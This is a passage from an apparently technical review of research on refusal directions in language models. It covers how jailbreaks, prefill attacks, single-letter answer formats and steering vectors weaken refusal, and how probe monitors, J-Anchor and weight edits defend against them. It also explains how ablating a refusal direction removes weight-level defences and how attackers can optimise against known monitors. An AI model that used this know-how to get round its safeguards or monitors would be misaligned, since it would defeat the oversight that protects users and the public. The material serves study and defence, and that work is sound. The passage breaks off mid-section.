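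Kirch and colleagues note that universal features may exist that their probes could not find, and their interventions give some evidence for this. They changed activations in the middle layer to make a small nonlinear probe classify them as successful or unsuccessful jailbreaks. On plain harmful requests, this raised average compliance from 21% to 41% in one direction and lowered it to 5% in the other. Linear probes had weaker effects, raising compliance to 28% and lowering it to 15%. Although the probes were trained on a mixture of attacks, these interventions also affected requests that contained no attack.

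Another approach is to explain each jailbreak separately. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, start with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. They use a sparse autoencoder to get a large set of candidate directions. Each step of their method replaces the jailbreak's value at one token and along one direction with the corresponding value from the plain request. The method picks the change that should bring the model's next word closest to a refusal, then recalculates and repeats. In early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an average of six to eight changes restored the first word of the refusal. In the larger Gemma-3-27B, it took about nine changes, in layers past the middle of the network.

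One of Kumar and Ahuja's examples is a role-play prompt that got Llama-3.1-8B to answer a question about buying guns illegally. Two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. The first strengthened a feature that is active on harmful requests, and the second weakened one that is active on harmless requests for computer code. On this reading, the jailbreak made the request look less harmful and more like ordinary programming work. The interpretation is uncertain because people have to guess a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it. When Kumar and Ahuja analysed the same jailbreak in an earlier layer, they could not explain why the last change needed to restore refusal strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions.

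Attacks that interfere with different features of a request may still reduce the same refusal signal a few layers later. In Llama's early layers, the method mostly changed tokens in the user's text, but by the middle layers it mostly changed template tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes also act at the template tokens. Ball and colleagues intervened in the middle of the network, where such a shared effect should be visible. Kirch and colleagues' probes could detect any trace that an attack leaves, whether or not it affects refusal.

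### When the prompt asks for a single letter

Refusal can also weaken when nobody is trying to attack the model. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question once with four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter, and once as an open-ended question without the options. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice form, even for questions it refused in most of ten open-ended attempts. It also chose the correct letter about as often for those questions as for ones it never refused in open-ended form. Safety tests in the multiple-choice format therefore measure what a model knows but provide little evidence of whether it would refuse.

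For the questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended form and less than 0.04 in the multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. The instruction to give only a letter made most of the difference. When the prompt added only the options and a sentence saying that this was a multiple-choice question, the probability of the word that usually opens a refusal was still between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05.

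Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. The researchers interpret these results as causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing.

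The competition may be real, but it can't explain the weak refusal direction, which was already weak at layer 11, while the disabled heads are in layers 24 to 31. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones at the same token, so something else must have kept the signal low. Part of the rise in the refusal word's probability is also simple arithmetic, since probabilities add up to one and a less likely letter leaves more for every other word. Disabling random heads does not control for this, because it left the letter as likely as before. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model from 2025, the difference in the refusal direction was small and noisy, and disabling the heads did not restore refusal.

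### Restoring the direction during a jailbreak

To find out whether the fall in the refusal direction causes compliance, a researcher could undo only that part of the jailbreak. Let s₀ be the projection onto r for the plain request at a given layer and template token. While the model processes the jailbreak version, the researcher replaces each corresponding activation x with

x' = x + (s₀ − r·x) r.

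This returns the projection to s₀ and leaves the components orthogonal to r unchanged. If the jailbreak did not lower the projection, the added vector is zero and has no effect. A vector of fixed length, as in Ball and colleagues' experiment, still shifts the activations in that case, so it can force a refusal regardless of how the jailbreak worked.

If C stands for the share of requests that the model answers, the part of the jailbreak's effect that depends on the direction is

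(C with jailbreak − C with direction restored) / (C with jailbreak − C for plain requests).

Suppose a model answers 5% of plain harmful requests, 80% with a jailbreak, and 20% with the jailbreak and the projection onto the refusal direction restored. The drop in the projection then accounts for 60 of the 75 percentage points that the jailbreak added, or 80% of its effect. If the model still answered 75% with the projection restored, the drop would be mostly a side effect. The reverse experiment would lower the projection on a plain request to the level seen under the jailbreak. Directional ablation goes further, since it removes the projection completely.

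Kumar and Ahuja's method comes closest, because it also restores values from the plain request. But it has thousands of directions to select from, and they judged success mainly by the first word of the answer. For GCG suffixes on small models, suppressing the refusal direction is probably a cause of the jailbreak. Interfering with the attention that a suffix attracts brings refusal back, and ablating the direction is enough to stop refusal in many models of that generation. For role-play and persuasion, suppression is more likely to be one cause among several, because the amount of suppression poorly matches the attack's success.

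In Winninger's experiments, removing five refusal directions from the newer 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model seldom made it comply. If a text jailbreak often succeeds on the same model, either it works by doing something other than suppressing refusal directions, or Winninger's method missed the directions that matter for refusal.

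## Monitors and defences that use these directions

A developer who hosts a model can read its activations during every conversation, which an outsider can't. The simplest way to use this access is to run a probe as a monitor. For each token, the probe turns the activation x into a score and then into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

z = w·x + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where the weights w and the number b come from training on labelled examples. The model has already computed x in order to write its answer, so the probe adds only a multiplication and an addition for each entry. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate this at 377,000 operations per token for a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 entries per layer. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or more than 20,000 times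 as many.

### Anthropic's probe

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained a probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe must score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations can open with the same harmless words before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening. The team therefore averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the error at each position by the exponential of that average. A position with an average of −3 then counts about 400 times less than one with an average of 3. Scoring the opening as harmless therefore adds little to the training loss, even if the conversation later turns harmful, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

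They tested the probe on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get past earlier safeguards, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The probe also did worse whenever it read fewer layers, which one would not expect if it worked because of a narrow bottleneck.

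In the full system, the probe screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The team compared it with three systems without a probe. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

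| System | Relative computing cost (%) | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 |

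The real-traffic figures in the last row come from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 use from December 2025, while the system ran in the background. Out of every million queries, the probe forwarded about 55,000 and the system flagged 500. At most 0.05% of queries were false alarms, since some of those 500 were presumably harmful.

The saving in compute is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. At the small-then-larger design's rate, that would happen nearly half the time. The probe's scores on attacks are better evidence that it adds something, because they agreed less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Redundancy requires this kind of independence, and on the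 7,000 test conversations the probe and the classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Such prompts are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The team compared a plain linear probe, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to judge each prompt.

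| Error rate (%) | Plain linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| False alarms, very long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed attacks, conversations that escalate | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
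| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The plain probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and the harmless code around it has 900,000 tokens that each score −1, the average is −0.999. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the harmless code can't dilute the request's score. It also passes each activation through a small neural network first, so it no longer reads a single direction. As with Anthropic's probe, the best monitor was less narrow than the simplest version.

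The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model used as a monitor. But a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would wrongly flag 7,000 prompts in every million, so it makes sense to check doubtful cases again. When Kramár and colleagues passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. They also report that their techniques did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Because an attacker who knows a monitor can optimize against it, developers have a reason to keep a probe's weights secret.

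### Why a good detector may be a bad control

A monitor can rely on information that the model doesn't use, but steering has to change something that later layers use, and change it in the right direction. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that detect a concept well but reliably steer the model away from it.

They computed difference-in-means vectors for the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, for five concepts including refusal and truthfulness. One vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking very well, scoring a random example with the trait above a random example without it 97% of the time. But adding more of this vector made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

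A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two numbers inside a model, u and v, are both 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and that the tendency to refuse is

y = 3u − v.

A probe that reads only v separates the two kinds of request perfectly, but adding to v lowers y and makes refusal less likely. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations for the two classes, and let g be the gradient of y, which is how much y changes with each entry. A direction w can detect the concept only if w·Δ is large compared with the ordinary variation in the activations. Adding w promotes the concept only if g·w is positive. In this example, Δ = (1, 1), g = (3, −1) and w = (0, 1), so w·Δ = 1 but g·w = −1.

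In the example, adding all of Δ would raise y by 2. Vectors for single heads capture only part of the difference between the classes, which may be why the reversal appears there, though Torop and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. They searched for such vectors and kept the three strongest for each combination of model and concept, so the study shows that they exist but not how common they are.

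The reversal can be corrected. Without generating any text, Torop and colleagues checked whether steering one head raised or lowered the concept's score in later heads. This check correctly classified 82% of 90 vectors as normal or reversed. They then used a standard method that steers the heads with the best detectors, but flipped the sign of any vector that failed the check. This improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal directions by their effect on the model's answers, so those directions are less prone to reversal.

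*Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. A probe reads one layer before each step, and if it predicts a harmful action, the system steers ten entries of that layer's activations. On three models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe classified 95 to 99% of steps correctly. Steering reduced the average attack success rate from 86% to 13%, but the share of broken outputs rose from 2% to 19%.

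The researchers then tested the system on harmful instructions hidden in the material the agent read during a harmless task. The probe did not reliably detect them, so a developer could not have relied on it to decide when to steer. When the researchers applied the steering anyway, the attack success rate fell from 87% to 7%.

These results are weaker evidence about the probe's own direction than they seem. The system picks the ten entries the probe weights most heavily, then adds the same amount to each, regardless of the weights' signs. In the main defence, a separate language model also compares candidate actions at different steering strengths and selects the best, so some of the success is due to that model. Steering in reverse turned most of the agents' refusals into harmful actions, so the control works both ways, as the symmetry argument predicts.

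### Restoring refusal during an attack

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues from there. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked internal signals in Llama-3.1-8B during 572 such attacks. They used the Jacobian lens to find directions for refusal words and harm-related words, and measured each signal in standard deviations above its average for harmless requests.

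| Average signal | Start of forced text | End of forced text | Model's own continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, successful attacks | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal, failed attacks | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness, successful attacks | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness, failed attacks | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

Successful and failed attempts at the same attack thus differed as the hijacking claim predicts. The gap in the last column may partly result from compliance, because a model that is already complying is unlikely to use words of refusal. But the gap was there before the model wrote anything.

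J-Anchor, the defence, uses the harmfulness signal that survives. It reads both signals just before the forced text begins and switches on only if they are high enough. At each later token, it adds whatever refusal is missing:

target = ρ × max(refusal before, harmfulness before),
correction = max(0, target − current refusal),

where ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. If the signals before the attack were 2 for refusal and 3 for harmfulness, and ρ = 3, the target is 9. The method therefore pushes refusal far above its original level. This makes it a stronger defence but a poor test of what caused the jailbreak, which would require returning the signal to its normal value and no further.

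The team tested it on four open-weight models, two of them released in 2026. The table gives attack success rates on 313 harmful requests when the attacker supplied the first 500 tokens of the answer.

| Attack success rate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.4 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| Constant refusal vector | 87.5 | 93.9 | 91.1 | 67.7 |
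| J-Anchor's rule, random directions | 80.5 | 0.3 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| Similar rule, one difference-in-means direction per layer | 4.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 17.9 |
| J-Anchor | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Adding the same refusal vector to every request was nearly useless against these attacks in three of the models. It also made Gemma refuse 80% of a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, compared with 12% without a defence and 16% with J-Anchor. Across two sets of such questions, J-Anchor raised refusals by at most about 5 percentage points.

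Random directions worked almost as well as J-Anchor in Gemma, so the result for that model is weak evidence about refusal directions. In the other three models, the choice of direction clearly mattered. A single difference-in-means direction per layer came fairly close to J-Anchor, although Yang and colleagues had tuned that version using the same sets of harmful requests. The defence may therefore depend more on the rule for when and how much to steer than on the Jacobian lens. Removing the initial check reduced Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of mathematics problems from 87% to 43%. When the target did not include harmfulness, 31% to 44% of the long prefill attacks on Llama succeeded.

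J-Anchor also helped against ordinary jailbreak prompts, but less consistently. On Qwen3.5-4B, it lowered the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 32% to 1%, and of prompts refined by another language model from 58% to 21%. The attackers had prepared both kinds against the unprotected model, so prompts designed with J-Anchor in mind might do better. In a further test, an attacking language model adapted its messages over several turns and supplied the start of the answer. J-Anchor switched on in 84 of 100 conversations, and only one of these ended in a harmful answer. Thirteen of the other 16 did, so most of the failures happened because J-Anchor didn't detect the attack.

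### Strengthening refusal in the weights

Probes and J-Anchor run alongside the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without them. They therefore protect only models that the developer hosts. A defence inside the weights would remain when someone downloads the model.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, propose such a defence, called rank-one safety injection. It finds a refusal direction r from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

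W' = W + α r mᵀ,

where m is the average of the rows of W and α sets the strength. For internal values z, the component now contributes

W'z = Wz + α (m·z) r.

The number m·z is the average entry of the original contribution Wz. The edit pushes towards refusal when this average is positive and away from refusal when it is negative. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee more refusal on every input, and whether it helps overall has to be tested.

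It did help in nine chat models from 2023 and 2024 with up to 14 billion parameters. Most already refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so jailbreaks are the more useful test. On one large set of jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 91% to 37% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 15% to 2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed. The models still answered at least 97% of ordinary harmless instructions, except for the two smallest, which answered 96% and 91%. But those instructions were not chosen to sound dangerous. In the J-Anchor comparison, a constant push towards refusal did the most damage on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

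Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited four "uncensored" models, whose makers had trained them to ignore safety rules. To get a usable refusal direction, they instructed the models to reject harmful requests, and they removed the instruction after the edit. Refusal rates, which had ranged from 24% to 66%, rose to between 46% and 100%. The model that reached 100% refused every plain harmful request but still complied with 82% of one set of jailbreaks, down from 90%.

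The edit doesn't depend on secrecy to work against people who can only send prompts. Against someone who can change the weights, it offers no protection if that person ablates the same direction:

(I − r rᵀ)(W + α r mᵀ) = (I − r rᵀ)W,

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The injected term lies entirely along r, so ablation removes all of it, however large α is. The result is exactly the model that the attacker would have obtained by ablating r from the original.

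## Steering experiments in which control weakened safety

A developer may steer a deployed model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making its answers shorter or less flattering. If the steering vector also weakens refusal, the model becomes easier to attack, even for people who can only send prompts and don't know it is being steered.

### How a trait vector can weaken refusal

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* measured this effect in six chat models from 2023 and 2024, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used answers to multiple-choice questions to compute difference-in-means vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They then steered the models while sending them 100 harmful requests, either plain or in one of two simple jailbreak templates. In one template, the model had to open with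 an agreeable sentence, and in the other, it could not use apologies or similar phrases.

Strong steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points for some traits and lowered it by up to 50 for others. These figures appear as percentages in the paper, but they are the steered rate minus the unsteered rate. On plain requests, the change was usually less than 15 points. Scores on two tests of general knowledge mostly changed by less than 5 points, so general damage to the models probably doesn't explain the changes in attack success.

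Overlap with the refusal direction r would have this effect, because adding a vector v with strength m changes the projection s by

Δs = m (v·r) = m |v| cos(v, r).

Suppose that v has length 8 and a cosine similarity of −0.25 with r, so at m = 1 it lowers s by 2. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever s exceeds 2. For a plain harmful request, s drops from 6 to 4, and the model still refuses. A weak jailbreak that lowers s to 3 fails without v, but v lowers s further to 1, and the model answers. A vector can therefore look almost harmless on plain requests and still make weak attacks much more effective.

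The measurements fit this account. For each vector, the researchers compared its cosine similarity to r with how quickly attack success rose as they steered more strongly. With the template that asked for an agreeable opening, similarity explained 85 to 91% of the variation between traits in the five larger models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it explained only 2% with that template, but 66% on plain requests and 88% with the other template. Each figure is based on only nine vectors.

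Vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness pointed away from the refusal direction and made attacks more successful. Vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed towards it and made attacks less successful, perhaps because requests for offensive or dangerous content normally activate refusal, so a vector for such content includes some of the refusal direction. Steering in the opposite direction roughly reversed these effects. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector also reduced refusals of harmless requests, while the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased them.

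The paper also reports that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, because the same difference in cosine similarity went with a larger change in attack success. But Δs depends on both the length and the angle of the steering vector v, while cosine similarity measures only the angle. Longer steering vectors in the larger models could therefore produce the same pattern, even if refusal works the same way in models of all sizes.

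When the researchers subtracted the component along r from each vector, the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15 to 25% in the larger models and 11% in the smallest, which is surprisingly little given how much that component predicts. They suggest that refusal also uses other directions, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed. If refusal does use other directions, a vector that points against r may usually point against those too, even after the subtraction. The correlation is therefore good evidence that trait vectors interfere with refusal, but weaker evidence that they do so through r alone.

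An attacker could also create the overlap deliberately. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) shows that someone who shares data for making a steering vector can tamper with the data so that the vector has its advertised effect but also suppresses refusal. A developer who tested only for the advertised effect would miss the change in refusal.

### Steering for compliance and format

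In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it toward two behaviors a developer might want, refusing fewer harmless requests and answering in JSON (a structured data format). They then attacked the steered models with programs that repeatedly rewrote harmful requests based on the model's answers. These programs could not see or change the steering.

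Both kinds of steering made the models more vulnerable on average. Attack success rates against steered models reached more than 80%, and in some cases nearly 99%. This is unsurprising for the compliance vector, which was a refusal direction with its sign reversed, although Xiong and colleagues had extracted it using only harmless instructions. The vector also had modest benefits in two of the models, reducing refusals of harmless instructions from 9% to 6% in Llama-2 and from 2% to zero in Llama-3. In Gemma, they fell from 18% to 1%.

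The JSON vector, which raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points, has no obvious connection with refusal. Xiong and colleagues argue that both vectors move harmful requests towards the region occupied by harmless ones and make the model less likely to open with words of refusal. A JSON answer begins with a bracket instead of an apology, which may be enough to make refusal less likely. Epifantsev and colleagues had seen something similar when they told a model to reply with a single letter.

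### Fewer false refusals, more successful jailbreaks

Checking that a steered model still refuses harmful requests can falsely reassure developers that they have avoided this problem, as Goyal and Daumé showed in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (March 2026). They used five steering methods to make four models answer more requests that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They chose the steering strength to keep refusals of harmful requests high, and gave the methods examples of harmful requests the model should still refuse.

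Partial orthogonalization is meant to separate false refusal from genuine refusal. It finds a direction for each, removes the genuine-refusal component from the false-refusal direction, and ablates what remains. The table compares it with ordinary difference-in-means steering. A separate classifier assigns the harm scores, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

| Harm score (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
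|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, no steering | 3 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| Plain requests, difference-in-means | 7 | 14 | 13 | 4 |
| Plain requests, partial orthogonalization | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks, no steering | 45 | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Jailbreaks, difference-in-means | 73 | 56 | 23 | 56 |
| Jailbreaks, partial orthogonalization | 70 | 52 | 17 | 50 |

Steering reduced false refusals. With difference-in-means, for example, Llama-3.1-8B answered 92% of the alarming but harmless requests, up from 84%. However, steering also made jailbreaks much more successful, though it reduced safety little or not at all on plain harmful requests. Across the five methods, Llama-3.1-8B's robustness fell by 19 to 30 percentage points, which the paper reports as a loss of 35 to 55% relative to the unsteered model's safety score.

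Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks moved the activations of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones. A vector that makes a model answer borderline questions will therefore also make it answer jailbroken harmful requests. A plain harmful request has a much higher s, so the model still refuses it and the ordinary safety test does not detect the change. However, the plot shows only two dimensions of the activations, so jailbroken and harmless requests may be easier to separate in others.

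Partial orthogonalization usually did less damage than difference-in-means, but it still raised the harm score on jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points, even though it is designed to leave genuine refusal intact. Overlap with a single refusal direction again explains only part of the loss. The loss also may not depend on a bottleneck. Any change that makes a model more likely to answer borderline requests could weaken safety in a similar way, including retraining without using an internal direction.

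### Random directions

The strongest challenge to the bottleneck explanation is that steering models along random directions, which were not chosen to affect refusal, can also make them comply with harmful requests. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), models that complied with none of 100 harmful requests without steering complied with 1 to 13% when steered this way, depending on the model. In the largest test, with 1,000 random directions per request, the compliance rate was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point at the same steering strength.

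They also tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B. Across all 100 requests, steering with these features broke refusal about as often as steering with random directions. In a comparison on a single request under identical conditions, the features broke refusal 1 to 4 percentage points more often. At least one refusal was broken by 817 of the features, and the most effective feature broke 35. Some of the most effective features represented ordinary concepts, such as brand identity or verbs that express possibility. The brand-identity feature also produced harmful answers through a company's public steering service, often after a disclaimer or a statement that the answer was fiction.

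A feature that made a model comply with one category of harmful request often failed to do so with others, so a developer could not identify the dangerous features by testing them on a few requests. Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027. They conclude that overlap with the refusal direction does not explain the loss of safety.

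A random vector should have little direct effect on a narrow bottleneck. In the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with any given direction. Adding a random vector as long as the activation itself would therefore change the activation's component along the given direction by only about 1.6% of that length. In the same model, Epifantsev and colleagues found that the cosine similarities for refused and harmless requests differed by about 0.08, several times the direct effect of a typical random vector. If random vectors nevertheless break refusal, some of its fragility must come from something other than the bottleneck.

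But a vector can weaken the refusal signal without pointing against it. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention block and MLP. Suppose steering adds a vector as long as the activation and at right angles to both the activation and r. The projection s stays the same, but the activation becomes √2 times as long, so the refusal signal is 29% weaker after rescaling. Signals in favour of answering shrink too, so this need not lead to compliance. Later layers could also convert a random disturbance into a change along r. Comparing vectors at the steered layer cannot rule out either effect. A better test would measure the refusal signal in later layers and restore it to its unsteered strength during steering.

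The unsteered models refused every request, so steering could only increase compliance. But in Ball and colleagues' experiments on older models, random vectors stopped 29 to 43% of jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. Large random disturbances may simply reverse some of a model's decisions in either direction, rather than reveal a specific weakness in refusal. Applying the same steering to harmless requests and counting new refusals would help to distinguish these explanations.

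The results also contain signs of a shared mechanism. If a feature's success on one request were unrelated to its success on others, an average success rate of 4.6% would give it a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.046)^100 ≈ 0.99

of defeating at least one refusal in 100. About 990 of the 1,000 features should then have done so. The actual figure of 817 sounds alarming, but it is lower than this, which means that the successes were concentrated in some features more than others.

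Averaging provides stronger evidence. Korznikov and colleagues averaged random vectors that had each succeeded on one particular request. The resulting vectors raised compliance on other requests to about four times the rate for random steering, on average across models. In Falcon3-7B, compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, though the method backfired in Qwen2.5-32B. As with the 11 kinds of refusal, averaging mainly preserves what the vectors share. If 25 otherwise perpendicular vectors each have a cosine similarity of 0.03 with some shared direction, their average has a similarity of

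0.03 / √(0.03² + (1 − 0.03²)/25) ≈ 0.15.

The average can therefore be a much better attack than any of the vectors that went into it. This suggests that the successful random vectors acted partly through one or a few shared directions, even if each vector overlapped only slightly with them. Those directions need not match the difference-in-means refusal direction.

*The Rogue Scalpel* shows that a developer can weaken refusal without steering noticeably along the known refusal direction, so removing that bottleneck would not make steering safe. But individual random directions broke refusal in only a few percent of cases in Llama-3.1-8B, while ablating the model's refusal direction stopped 97% of refusals in an earlier experiment. General fragility can explain occasional failures, but a bottleneck better explains why a targeted attack works so reliably.

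### Keeping the trait without the damage

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that the part of a steering vector that weakens refusal can be separated from the useful part. If they are right, developers may not have to choose between control and safety. Both had worked on the earlier study of trait vectors, in which removing the refusal direction helped only a little. In the 2026 paper, they instead learn which direction to remove, represented by a unit vector q. They remove the component of a steering vector v along q, then rescale the result, v*, to the original length of v.

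A search adjusts q until the steered model is at least as likely to use words of refusal on harmful requests as the unsteered model. It also has to keep the effect on the trait close to the original and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. The search minimizes

L = L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε₁) + λ₂(L_false − ε₂),

where L_safety measures lost refusals, L_effect measures changes to the intended steering, and L_false measures new false refusals. The ε's set how much change is acceptable. If either limit is exceeded, the corresponding λ rises and the search gives that requirement more weight.

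The experiments tested vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility, here meaning a willingness to accept correction. The table gives average attack success over these three traits and seven conditions, one with plain requests and six with jailbreaks. The figures in brackets are for the worst combination of trait and condition.

| Attack success rate (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
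|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

On average, the corrected vectors kept 88 to 113% of the original effect on the traits. They kept the least, about 75%, for positive steering in Qwen2.5-14B. The correction also worked against three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had not used in training, including adversarial suffixes. On harmless questions that sound alarming, the false refusal rate never rose more than about 3 percentage points above the unsteered level. A vector for concise answers, which has little to do with safety, had raised attack success in Qwen2.5-7B by 8 points. The corrected version lowered it by 12 points and still made the answers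 shorter.

These are strong practical results, but they do not show that the damage occupies a single dimension. Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four or eight learned directions and found that removing one gave the best balance. But for any given steering vector v, removing several directions subtracts a single vector p, the part of v that lies in the space they span. Removing only the direction of p gives the same v*. One direction can therefore always do as well as eight, and any differences in the results must come from the search for directions.

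In both Qwen models, the correction also lowered average attack success below the unsteered level. Removing a harmful component should only restore that level, but the search also rewards extra refusal. This doesn't fully explain the results in Qwen2.5-7B, where the corrected vectors reduced the success of most attacks whether they were added or subtracted. If the vectors worked only by moving activations along r, reversing them should have reversed the effect. Perhaps they also disrupt whatever the jailbreak depends on, as random vectors seemed to do in Ball and colleagues' experiments.

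Some evidence suggests that different traits share a harmful component. The learned directions for the three traits had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of these directions from a sycophancy vector, the vector raised attack success by 4.7 percentage points instead of 10.6. Removing a direction learned for sycophancy itself lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered level. A developer could therefore reuse part of the correction for a new vector but would still need to adapt it.

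The separation also depends on the search's other requirements. When Li and Kasneci dropped the limit on false refusals for one vector in Llama-3.1-8B, false refusals rose by 13 percentage points. When they also dropped the requirement to preserve the trait, false refusals rose by 50 points and the steering stopped working. They call the harmful component separable but "tightly entangled" with the useful one. In effect, their method finds a different vector that influences the trait in much the same way without weakening refusal. This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's finding that quite different vectors can have similar effects. A developer who finds one unsafe vector may therefore be able to replace it with a safer one.

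### Training that decides which channel wins

The models in these experiments had not been designed for steering. Gupta and Pignatelli (2026), in *LS-AR*, built steering into the model itself. Their system has a separate channel that carries a vector for the current goal, so that the model does not lose track of the goal when the original instructions drop out of the text it can see. In each layer, the goal vector P determines how much to scale and shift the activation h:

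h' = norm(h) ⊙ (1 + γ) + β,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and the model computes γ and β from P using learned matrices.

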